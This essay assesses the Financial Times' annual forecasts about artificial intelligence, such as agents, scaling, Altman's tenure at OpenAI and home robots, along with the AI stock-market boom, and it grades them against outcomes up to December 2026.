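In the Financial Times (2017), Armstrong wrote that worthwhile forecasting has an empirical method, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had described in the same newspaper. Forecasters make many precise predictions, give each a probability, keep count and study the failures. Armstrong admitted that the FT's own exercise was looser and binary, and defended it as a set of short summaries of what experienced journalists thought would matter in the coming year, and why. That defence is reasonable, but it means that the journalists' reasoning needs checking as well as their answers.

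Harford (2014), in *How to see into the future*, told FT readers about Tetlock's forecasting tournament, partly funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which thousands of people forecast events such as whether Greece would default. In 2023 the FT ran a small, similar contest between 95 of Tetlock's "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in such tournaments) and about 8,500 readers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, the superforecasters averaged 0.91 over nine questions and the readers 0.73, according to the copy of the results in Longterm Wiki's *Superforecasters Financial Times 2023*. The account comes from Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work. The superforecasters could update their answers all year, while the reader poll closed early, but they still did better on eight of the nine questions when the organisers compared only the forecasts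 from the start of February.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published AI forecasts with confidence levels. For example, he gave a 70 per cent chance that programs would learn Atari games more efficiently, and a 50 per cent chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. When he later reviewed his results, he pointed out that counting how many forecasts were true or false gave an incomplete picture of his ability. He also marked one forecast false because a program had come fourth in a tournament when he had specified third or better. The FT's questions about AI have rarely been precise enough to be judged this strictly.

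### The missing questions

The lists for 2016, 2017, 2018 and each year from 2020 to 2023 contain no question about AI, though they do contain questions about technology companies. For 2017 the writers considered whether Apple would remain the world's most valuable company and whether Uber would go public, and for 2018 they considered how many Model 3 cars Tesla would make. John Naughton's *20 Questions for 2020*, a summary of that year's list, includes 5G networks, Disney's streaming service, Uber's profits and the regulation of big technology companies. The reasoning on regulation survives in *The Big Questions Facing Us In 2020* (2019) and covers privacy, competition and whether the law should treat technology companies as publishers.

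The Financial Times' lists of forecasts for 2022 and 2023 had no questions about AI. *Forecasting the world in 2022* had questions on digital art tokens, cryptocurrency and musicians' quarrels with streaming services. ChatGPT came out that November. The next list appeared about a month later, and its technology questions were whether Twitter would survive Elon Musk, whether another big cryptocurrency company would fail and whether any streaming platforms would merge. A month isn't long to notice a new product, and the paper did cover AI elsewhere, as when Thornhill wrote about language models that September. But the lists were meant to pick out what would matter in the coming year, and in 2023 AI mattered more than any of those three subjects.

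A tally of right and wrong forecasts misses this kind of error because it covers only the questions the forecasters asked. The Financial Times admitted a similar omission in *Forecasting the world in 2021*, where Buckley wrote, "A global pandemic was not on FT forecasters' radar screen", and added that it had not been on anyone else's. He could not have said quite the same about AI in 2022, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 two years before.

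The technology reporters did make a forecast about AI for 2020, in a separate list without yes-or-no answers. In the Financial Times' *What will happen in tech in 2020* (2019), Waters expected progress to slow. He predicted "a definite nip in the air" but not a full "AI winter", a period when the field falls out of favour. He thought the limits of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would become obvious as companies struggled to get results from their own data. He also expected at least one well-known company to embarrass itself by trusting an algorithm too much.

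Waters was wrong about research. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of 2020 and AlphaFold 2 that November, making the year one of the field's best so far. He was more accurate about ordinary companies, many of which did struggle to make use of their data. The embarrassing example he had forecast came a year late, when the American property site Zillow closed its house-buying business in November 2021 because it couldn't predict prices well enough. Waters had judged the science by how well its customers were doing. That is a natural mistake for a business newspaper, but it was a serious one here because the research that mattered was not yet for sale.

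That year, *The Economist*'s annual preview included answers from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which Brookings' *The world in 2020 as forecast by The Economist* (2020) quotes. The answers predicted turbulence in the world economy, major changes in China and defeat for Trump. The first two predictions are too vague to be proved wrong, and one correct call on a two-way election is no evidence of skill. Still, the preview showed readers a language model's output three years before ChatGPT made such models famous.

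### Would OpenAI sack Sam Altman again?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, and took him back within days. In the Financial Times' *FT writers’ predictions for the world in 2024*, Murgia predicted that this would not happen again. She gave three reasons: all but one of the original directors had gone, Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board, and OpenAI would change its governance so that Altman could not end up in the same position.

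Altman kept his job. The Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2025* lists the five answers the paper got wrong for 2024, and its answer about Altman is not among them.

The answer held up better than the reasons given for it. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI. The State of AI Report, the annual survey that Hogarth used to co-write, had predicted such an investigation and counted the prediction as correct because both American and British regulators were looking into the deal. OpenAI's board also kept its legal power to remove Altman, who rejoined it in March 2024 alongside three new directors. The memory of the first attempt to remove him protected him, because most of the staff had then threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Murgia's point about the departed directors comes closest to this explanation.

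It was also an easy question. Few chief executives lose their jobs in any given year, and few boards would repeat a decision that had nearly emptied the company. A forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a no at 90 per cent or more, so getting it right shows little skill. Other OpenAI leaders did leave in 2024, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in September. A question about them would have been harder, and more useful to anyone following the company.

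### Usable agents

For 2025 Murgia answered yes to the question "Will we have AI agents we can use?" By an agent she meant software on a phone or in a web browser that completes digital tasks, such as filling in forms, putting together a grocery order, sending emails or transcribing calls. She expected products from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and thought the agent that caught on could eventually become people's main route to the digital world.

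The paper seems to have counted its forecast about agents as correct. In his review of 2025, Buckley names six of the seven errors, and agents are not among them. The seventh is almost certainly the forecast that Israel and the US would not strike Iran's nuclear plants, which they struck in June.

All four companies released agents of some kind during the year. OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and order groceries through a web browser, to its highest-paying American subscribers in January, and a successor to ordinary paying users in July. Phones could already transcribe calls in 2024, so part of what she predicted already existed when she wrote.

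It is harder to say whether people could *use* these agents, because the question set no standard for that. Alan Beattie's forecast in the same list, that Trump would start a full-scale tariff war, can be checked because Beattie defined this as tariffs of at least 10 per cent on at least half of US imports by the end of the year. Murgia could have specified, say, an agent that completes nine grocery orders out of ten without help, and her forecast might well have failed that test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that, despite the hype, agents had not turned out to be reliable. He is a long-standing critic of large language models and was marking his own predictions at the time (sixteen out of seventeen correct, by his count), but he had a good case about the shopping and form-filling agents of 2025.

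Murgia's answer was right, but her examples were about the household and left out programming, the office work in which agents first came into heavy use. Agents that write and test code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, became everyday tools for many developers within months. Code suits an agent because the agent can run it, see the error and try again, whereas a mistake in a grocery order becomes obvious only when the order arrives.

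Her caution looks sound compared with the forecasts of the industry's leaders. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025: Musk's that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code by the end of the year. It reported in January 2026 that none had come true.

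Amodei's forecast has since come partly true, though late and at one company, his own. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Anthropic had passed that level. This is far from all code everywhere, but it would have been unwise to dismiss the forecast altogether because it missed its date. Accepting the sceptics' verdict on agents would also have been unwise, because models in METR's tests can now complete much longer software tasks than they could then. But METR requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is too unreliable for tasks such as sending emails to the right people.

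### Scaling and the "killer app"

Waters also made predictions in the Financial Times' *Four AI predictions for 2025*. Two were about Nvidia and the stock market. In the others, he asked whether AI development would stall and whether a "killer app" would emerge, meaning a use so attractive that people adopt the technology to get it.

On the first, he thought that training ever-larger models on more data with more computing power was bringing diminishing returns, as even some of the industry's optimists had conceded. In the long run AI would lose a dependable source of improvement, but he expected other advances to "more than take up the slack" over the next 12 months. He had in mind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a series of steps and check their first attempts before they answer.

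The second half of this forecast was excellent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time and whose weights anyone could download. In July, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Waters doubted whether these systems' reasoning was comparable to that of humans, but he didn't let that doubt affect his forecast of what they would achieve. He also avoided his 2020 mistake of treating current disappointments as the trend, and looked for what might replace the method that was producing smaller gains.

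The first half is harder to grade. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and the largest model OpenAI had offered, was only a modest improvement for its cost, which fits his view. Companies had also scaled up more slowly than some had expected. The State of AI Report had predicted that somebody would spend more than $1bn on training a single model by 2024, and marked this a miss. But in November 2025 Google's researchers credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to better pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Reasoning models also depend on scale, since they use a lot of computing power in a later stage of training and each time they answer. The gain from one way of using computing power had faded, but Waters's longer-term worry, that AI would lose a dependable source of improvement, had not come true by the end of 2026.

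On the killer app, he expected the first demonstrations of software that would absorb all of a person's digital information and take over whole parts of their life. He thought companies would be wary of releasing it widely because it was unreliable, and users would be wary of trusting it. People would be left with "AI in everything", sometimes helpful and sometimes intrusive. This forecast and Murgia's yes on agents can both be right, because she forecast that agents would be available and he forecast that most people would not yet hand their lives over to them.

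His prediction describes most people's phones at the end of 2025 well, but it fits less well with the growth of ChatGPT and Claude Code. ChatGPT went from about 300mn weekly users in December 2024 to 800mn in October 2025, which suggests that for many people the killer app was the chatbot they already had. Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1bn a year within six months of its full release, and Waters, like Murgia, had not mentioned programming. He was right if a killer app has to be new and for everybody, but not if it only has to make a large group of people unwilling to work without it.

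### Robots and hit songs in 2026

The list for 2026 has two questions about AI products and one about whether the AI bubble will burst. The answers to the two product questions are provisional until 31 December.

Elaine Moore answered yes to "Will we have home robots?" She cited Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for which the Californian start-up 1X began taking orders in October 2025, promising delivery in 2026. Tesla, Figure AI and Unitree were developing competitors. She acknowledged that human dexterity is expensive to recreate, even for folding laundry, and that Neo was not yet fully autonomous. She expected only wealthy early adopters to buy one. Logos Pres, a news site that summarised the list, took this to mean that humanoid robots would reach the market but remain a costly niche product.

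Marcus made a seemingly opposite forecast, that domestic humanoid robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". Both could claim success if a few hundred rich households took delivery of a robot that year that often needed a person to steer it remotely, because Moore's answer requires very little to happen. A better test would be how many robots are doing chores in ordinary homes without a remote operator. On that, her own reasoning is closer to Marcus's forecast than her yes suggests.

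Ludovic Hunter-Tilney, who writes about pop music, predicted that no entirely AI-generated song would top the main US or UK singles charts, although an AI act called Breaking Rust had reached number one in an obscure US country chart in 2025. The songs from the Netflix film *KPop Demon Hunters* had shown that fictional performers can have big hits, but he credited their success to storylines and characters that AI could not match. He argued that AI also could not fabricate the personal appeal of Olivia Rodrigo or a feud like the one between Kendrick Lamar and Drake.

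His example of the film works against his argument, because it shows that listeners will accept a singer who doesn't exist if somebody supplies a good story, and people could write one for an AI act. His answer is easier to defend than his argument, because the question says "entirely", which rules out any song where a producer rewrites a verse or records a real voice. The State of AI Report had used a less demanding test for 2024, counting an AI-generated song as a hit if it reached the top ten of the main US chart or a Spotify list.

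## Did its writers judge the AI stock market boom correctly?

The FT's questions about the stock market left room for argument, although forecasts about share prices should have been easier to check than those about home robots, because an index closes at a definite level every day. In its list for 2023, the Financial Times asked whether the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, would fall by at least 10 per cent, and the markets columnist Katie Martin answered yes. US shares had lost around a fifth of their value in 2022. She expected further losses because central banks were in no hurry to reverse their rapid interest rate rises, and because profit forecasts and share prices did not fully reflect the recessions she thought were coming.

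The index rose 24 per cent instead. The Financial Times counted her answer as wrong and said that seven technology stocks, which investors call the Magnificent Seven, had driven most of the gain: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, more than tripled in value. Martin's reasons had concerned interest rates and recession, not AI.

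The paper judged her forecast by the change over the whole year. But the S&P 500 fell 10.3 per cent between the end of July and 27 October 2023 before it recovered, and a reader could fairly have taken the question to mean a temporary fall like that. Her forecast for 2026 has the same ambiguity.

### The warning of March 2024

In *Beware AI euphoria*, a March 2024 column, Rana Foroohar accepted that AI might turn out to be as important as electricity or the internet. But she thought share prices already assumed the whole transformation, which would take decades and was not certain to happen. She expected AI companies to pay more for energy, water and copyrighted material. A senior employee at a leading AI company had told her that the profit assumptions rested "more on speculation than substance". The Magnificent Seven also made up a historically extreme share of the S&P 500, and Morgan Stanley's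 wealth managers had found that shares usually struggled after such peaks.

Her Financial Times column cited a calculation that Nvidia's future dividends would take 4,500 years to equal its share price. This is the column's most striking number, but also its weakest. It matches a price of about $720 divided by a yearly dividend of 16 cents, so it assumes the dividend would never rise. Nvidia more than doubled the dividend within three months. Fast-growing companies also pay out very little of their profit. Dividing the same price by Nvidia's earnings per share, about $12, gives 60 years. That was still expensive, but quick growth could justify it.

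Nvidia was worth about $2.3tn when she wrote. In October 2025 it became the first company to reach $5tn, as Khaleej Times noted. That December the Magnificent Seven made up 34 per cent of the S&P 500, up from a little under 30 per cent. She had expected this concentration to correct itself, but it increased. She was right that copyright would cost AI companies money. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5bn for using pirated books, though this was less than 1 per cent of its valuation that month.

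### Two forecasts for 2025

In the Financial Times list for 2025, the columnist Gillian Tett answered the question "Will the Magnificent Seven take a fall?" with "No, but they won't ride a lot higher either." She saw no reason for a collapse because American business was dynamic and investors were excited about AI. But she did not expect the shares to gain much, because capital spending had grown so fast that it might damage profits, hype had made disappointment inevitable, and some investors were already moving to smaller technology companies because of high prices.

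Her "no" was right over the year as a whole, since all seven shares rose. Her qualification was wrong for the group, which gained about 22 per cent on average, compared with 16 per cent for the S&P 500. Alphabet rose 65 per cent and Nvidia 39 per cent, while the other five gained between 5 and 15 per cent, close to what she had described. The paper gave her full credit because it scored only the yes-or-no answer, but someone deciding whether to keep the shares needed the qualification more, because "no fall" fits a gain of 2 per cent as well as one of 22. A better question would have been whether the seven would beat the rest of the market.

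Along with his forecasts on scaling and the killer app, Waters made two about the market for the same year. He expected Nvidia to have a bumpy quarter or two while it changed products, but thought it would stay "comfortably ahead" of rivals because it moved faster and customers depended on its software. He also expected a "highly volatile year, with some big corrections along the way".

Both were good calls. Nvidia lost $589bn in value on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model alarmed investors, and was worth $5tn nine months later. The S&P 500 fell 19 per cent between February and early April and then climbed to new records. Waters's account of what would move the market was less complete. He thought it depended on interest rate cuts and on confidence in Trump's plans for deregulation and lower taxes, but he left out Trump's tariffs, which Beattie had forecast and which were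 the main cause of the spring fall.

### Two kinds of bubble

By October 2025 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks were warning that share prices had reached levels last seen before the dotcom crash of 2000. Technology investors often replied that this was a good kind of bubble. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) used their distinction between industrial and financial bubbles. In an industrial bubble, investors put too much money into a real technology and many lose it, but they leave behind something useful, as railway and telecoms investors did. In a financial bubble, speculation drives up asset prices and leaves little of use when it ends. Thornhill thought there was a "strong likelihood" that both were under way.

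He gave the optimists' case through Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who told him that bubbles were great because they directed capital into new infrastructure. Schmidt said that a company that built AGI, and then a superintelligence that solved the world's hardest problems, would probably be worth more than any other company in history.

This argument can justify almost any price. A 5 per cent chance of one day being worth $10tn would support a value of $500bn, before discounting for the wait, and nobody can measure whether the chance is 5 per cent or 0.5. Thornhill saw this problem and wrote that shares like OpenAI's and Palantir's at worst resembled expensive lottery tickets. OpenAI was valued at $500bn while on course to burn through $8.5bn of cash that year, and Palantir, a data company, traded at 225 times its expected annual profit. Even OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, thought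 there was a bubble and that many people would lose a lot of money.

Thornhill also questioned how much an AI bust would leave behind. He cited the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, who estimated that a third of AI capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as Nvidia's processors, which can do the most advanced work for only about three years. A processor bought in 2025 therefore has to pay for itself by about 2028, whereas a railway has decades to attract passengers. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with railways, but it applies to only a third of the spending. Much of the rest goes into longer-lasting assets such as buildings and power supply.

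Private valuations supported his suspicion of speculation. Ten loss-making AI start-ups had gained nearly $1tn in value in 12 months, according to ComSoc Techblog's summary of an FT report. But a year later, the prices that worried him were not obviously absurd. By November 2026, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $50bn, making its 2025 valuation of $500bn about ten times revenue. Whether that was a fair price depends on how much of the revenue becomes profit.

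### Boom or bubble?

On 29 December, two months after Thornhill's column, the Financial Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2025) took the opposite view. The Irish Times reprinted the opinion article without a byline. The article defines a bubble as a price above any rational estimate of future returns, and argues that this must involve mania or irrationality, while a boom can go bust without either.

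The article describes two ways sensible investors lose money. They may overestimate a new technology because nobody yet knows what it can do, or they may be right about the technology but pick the wrong companies. In the 1990s, for example, some investors saw the value of the internet and bought Yahoo and Lycos, when Google was still a startup in a garage.

The article's main argument is that the companies spending the money had existing businesses to protect. Chatbots threatened Alphabet's search business, and AI could also disrupt social media, smartphones and online shopping. The article puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon at about $12tn. If they spent $600bn on AI, that would be 5 per cent of their value, a plausible insurance premium even if AI creates little new value. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion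 dollars was a smaller risk than falling behind.

This explains the spending well but is less convincing as a defence of share prices. Each company is insuring itself partly against the others, so all of them could spend heavily and end up no safer. Insurance spending also supports Nvidia's sales only while the fear lasts, whereas Nvidia's share price reflects expectations of many years of sales.

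The definition is also narrower than the one many economists use, which doesn't require mania. In a "rational bubble", a buyer knowingly pays more than an asset's future income is worth because they expect to sell it to someone else for even more. The article comes close to excusing even the dotcom boom, calling it remarkably rational, although the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 78 per cent after it ended. If "bubble" doesn't cover that boom, the word is of little use as a warning. For someone with a pension in AI shares, the size of a fall matters more than whether the boom before it is called a bubble. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, reported research which found that a correction could be severe whether AI share prices were speculative or rational.

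### Martin's forecast for 2026

Two days later the Financial Times published its list of forecasts for 2026, in which Martin answered yes to "Will the AI bubble burst?" She wrote that "the hype has already peaked" and that investors were asking technology companies harder questions. Google's progress threatened Nvidia, and Meta's shares had fallen. She expected the biggest companies to survive even if AI disappointed, which would help limit any broad market sell-offs to 10 to 15 per cent. She also expected embarrassing losses in venture capital and private equity, and "blow-ups in smaller companies".

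Martin and the December article's unnamed writer agreed on more than their answers suggest. Both thought that the largest companies were strong and that many investors might lose money. But Martin gave a year and a range in her forecast, so it can be checked part by part.

The table gives closing levels, rounded to whole points, from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The figures for the end of 2025 and 20 November are calculated from the gains ABC News lists.

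| | End of 2025 | 6 October 2026 | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,846 | 7,819 | 6,910 | 7,297 |
| Change since 6 October | | | −11.6% | −6.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,242 | 27,600 | 22,618 | 24,187 |
| Change since 6 October | | | −18.1% | −12.4% |

Her claim that the hype had already peaked was wrong by at least nine months. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October, 14 per cent above its level at the start of the year, and Nvidia's value was then approaching $6tn. The index fell in the autumn but was still up 6.6 per cent for the year on 4 December, so a reader who had sold an S&P 500 fund because of her forecast would have been worse off by then than one who had kept it.

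Her range has held so far, as the largest fall in the S&P 500 was 11.6 per cent. This was not trivial to get right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, cites a study by the broker E*Trade of the 14 times since 1983 that the index had first closed at least 10 per cent below a record. Five of those falls later exceeded 20 per cent. The Nasdaq's fall was outside her range, but she had written about the broad market and the Nasdaq is weighted towards technology. Taiwan's main index had its worst week since 1997. An earlier fall, in March, took the S&P 500 about 7 per cent below its starting level for the year, but Choe (2026), in *US stocks rise to a new record*, links that to the war in Iran and the price of oil.

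The forecast about Nvidia was broadly right, but not for the reasons the FT gave. Shares in Nvidia and other leading chipmakers fell by about 12 to 14 per cent on 20 November, and Nvidia's fell another 7.8 per cent on 4 December. Competition from Google was not the main reason on either day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, and senators were questioning him about advanced chips that had ended up in China. Borrowing had also become more expensive. In the same list, the FT had forecast that central banks would probably keep cutting interest rates in 2026, but by December investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise them.

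Doubts about AI itself also played a part. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a deeper worry that AI would not produce enough profit to pay for the chips and data centres. The worry followed a report that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below the company's own target for the fourth quarter. Shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, sank to their lowest in more than three years.

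Capital spending had not collapsed, as it would have if an industrial bubble had ended. In early October AMD's chief executive said demand for computing still exceeded supply, and a month later The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) was still warning about what would happen when the investment surge ended. Lenders had become more careful. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had to offer a yield of 8.3 per cent to sell $32bn of debt, and one analyst thought weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would find it harder to raise money. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 per cent on 4 December.

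### Anthropic and Character.AI

The best evidence that no bubble had burst is that Anthropic sold $81bn of shares during the sell-off. Its flotation on 19 November was the largest on record and valued it at $1.414tn, up from $183bn in a private fundraising 14 months earlier. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day and fell about 9 per cent on the second. Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that they dropped below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

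A record flotation can also come near the top of a market. AT&T Wireless held what was then the largest in US history in April 2000, a month after the Nasdaq peaked.

Anthropic's accounts support either reading. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17bn, up from $1.4bn a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567m, or about 3 per cent of revenue. The net loss was $23.3bn, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. The company's $895bn of future spending commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure, matter more. They equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Revenue grew 47 per cent in that quarter, and another year of growth at that rate would reduce the figure to less than three years. But quarterly growth was already slowing quickly, from 144 per cent the quarter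 before.

Anthropic's shares rose while OpenAI's revenue stalled, which fits the December article's second case, in which investors are right about a technology but unsure who will win. The rise in Anthropic's shares also makes large venture losses harder to find. Fortune reported on the day of the flotation that Sound Ventures had turned $435m into an Anthropic stake worth $7bn. One fund's success is weak evidence about other funds, whose losses often take years to appear because private companies are revalued only occasionally. There is therefore little evidence for or against this part of Martin's forecast.

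On a literal reading, her forecast of a blow-up covers Character.AI, a smaller AI company that failed in 2026. The company, which offers chatbots that play characters, was once valued at more than $1bn. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer bid just over $32m for its platform at auction.

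Character.AI is poor evidence for her reasoning, though. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A company with those problems could have failed even in a rising market. It also wasn't much of a loss for venture capital, since the early investors sold out at a profit after Google paid a reported $2.7bn in 2024 to license its technology and hire its founders. A clearer case would be an AI company with no such lawsuits that failed because investors stopped funding its losses.

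In November, Martin (2026) was still asking *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, and wrote that any reasonable person could see the hallmarks of an unsustainable party. Two weeks later, in a Financial Times column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, she said AI fever in the markets had begun to recede and that US shares were heading for one of their worst years in two decades. The S&P 500 was then up less than 1 per cent for the year. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) was more emphatic in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, although he admitted he was less sure than he had been about the housing bubble 20 years before.

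As of 4 December, "burst" was too strong a word. Both indices were higher than at the start of the year, and investors were still paying a large premium for the year's biggest new AI share. She was much better at estimating how far the market would fall than when, though a bad end to December could still change both assessments.

### Claims without a date

Most of the other warnings cannot be proved wrong yet because their writers gave no deadline. Foroohar expected the cost of energy and water to rise "in the future". Tett wrote that not even AI could escape financial gravity in the long run. Waters thought Wall Street could succumb to AI hype "for some time yet", which fits almost any outcome. Thornhill did not say when either of the bubbles he described would end. The December article allows for a bust at any time without conceding that there was a bubble.

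Some of the people they quoted were more specific. Schmidt told Thornhill he expected to be proved right in five or ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. Foroohar mocked a forecast by the investment firm ARK that AI would add $40tn to world output by 2030. Economists will be able to check that forecast if they can agree on how much of the growth to credit to AI. If the estimate of a three-year life for AI processors is right, the companies that bought them in 2025 should know by the end of 2028 whether the processors earned back their cost.
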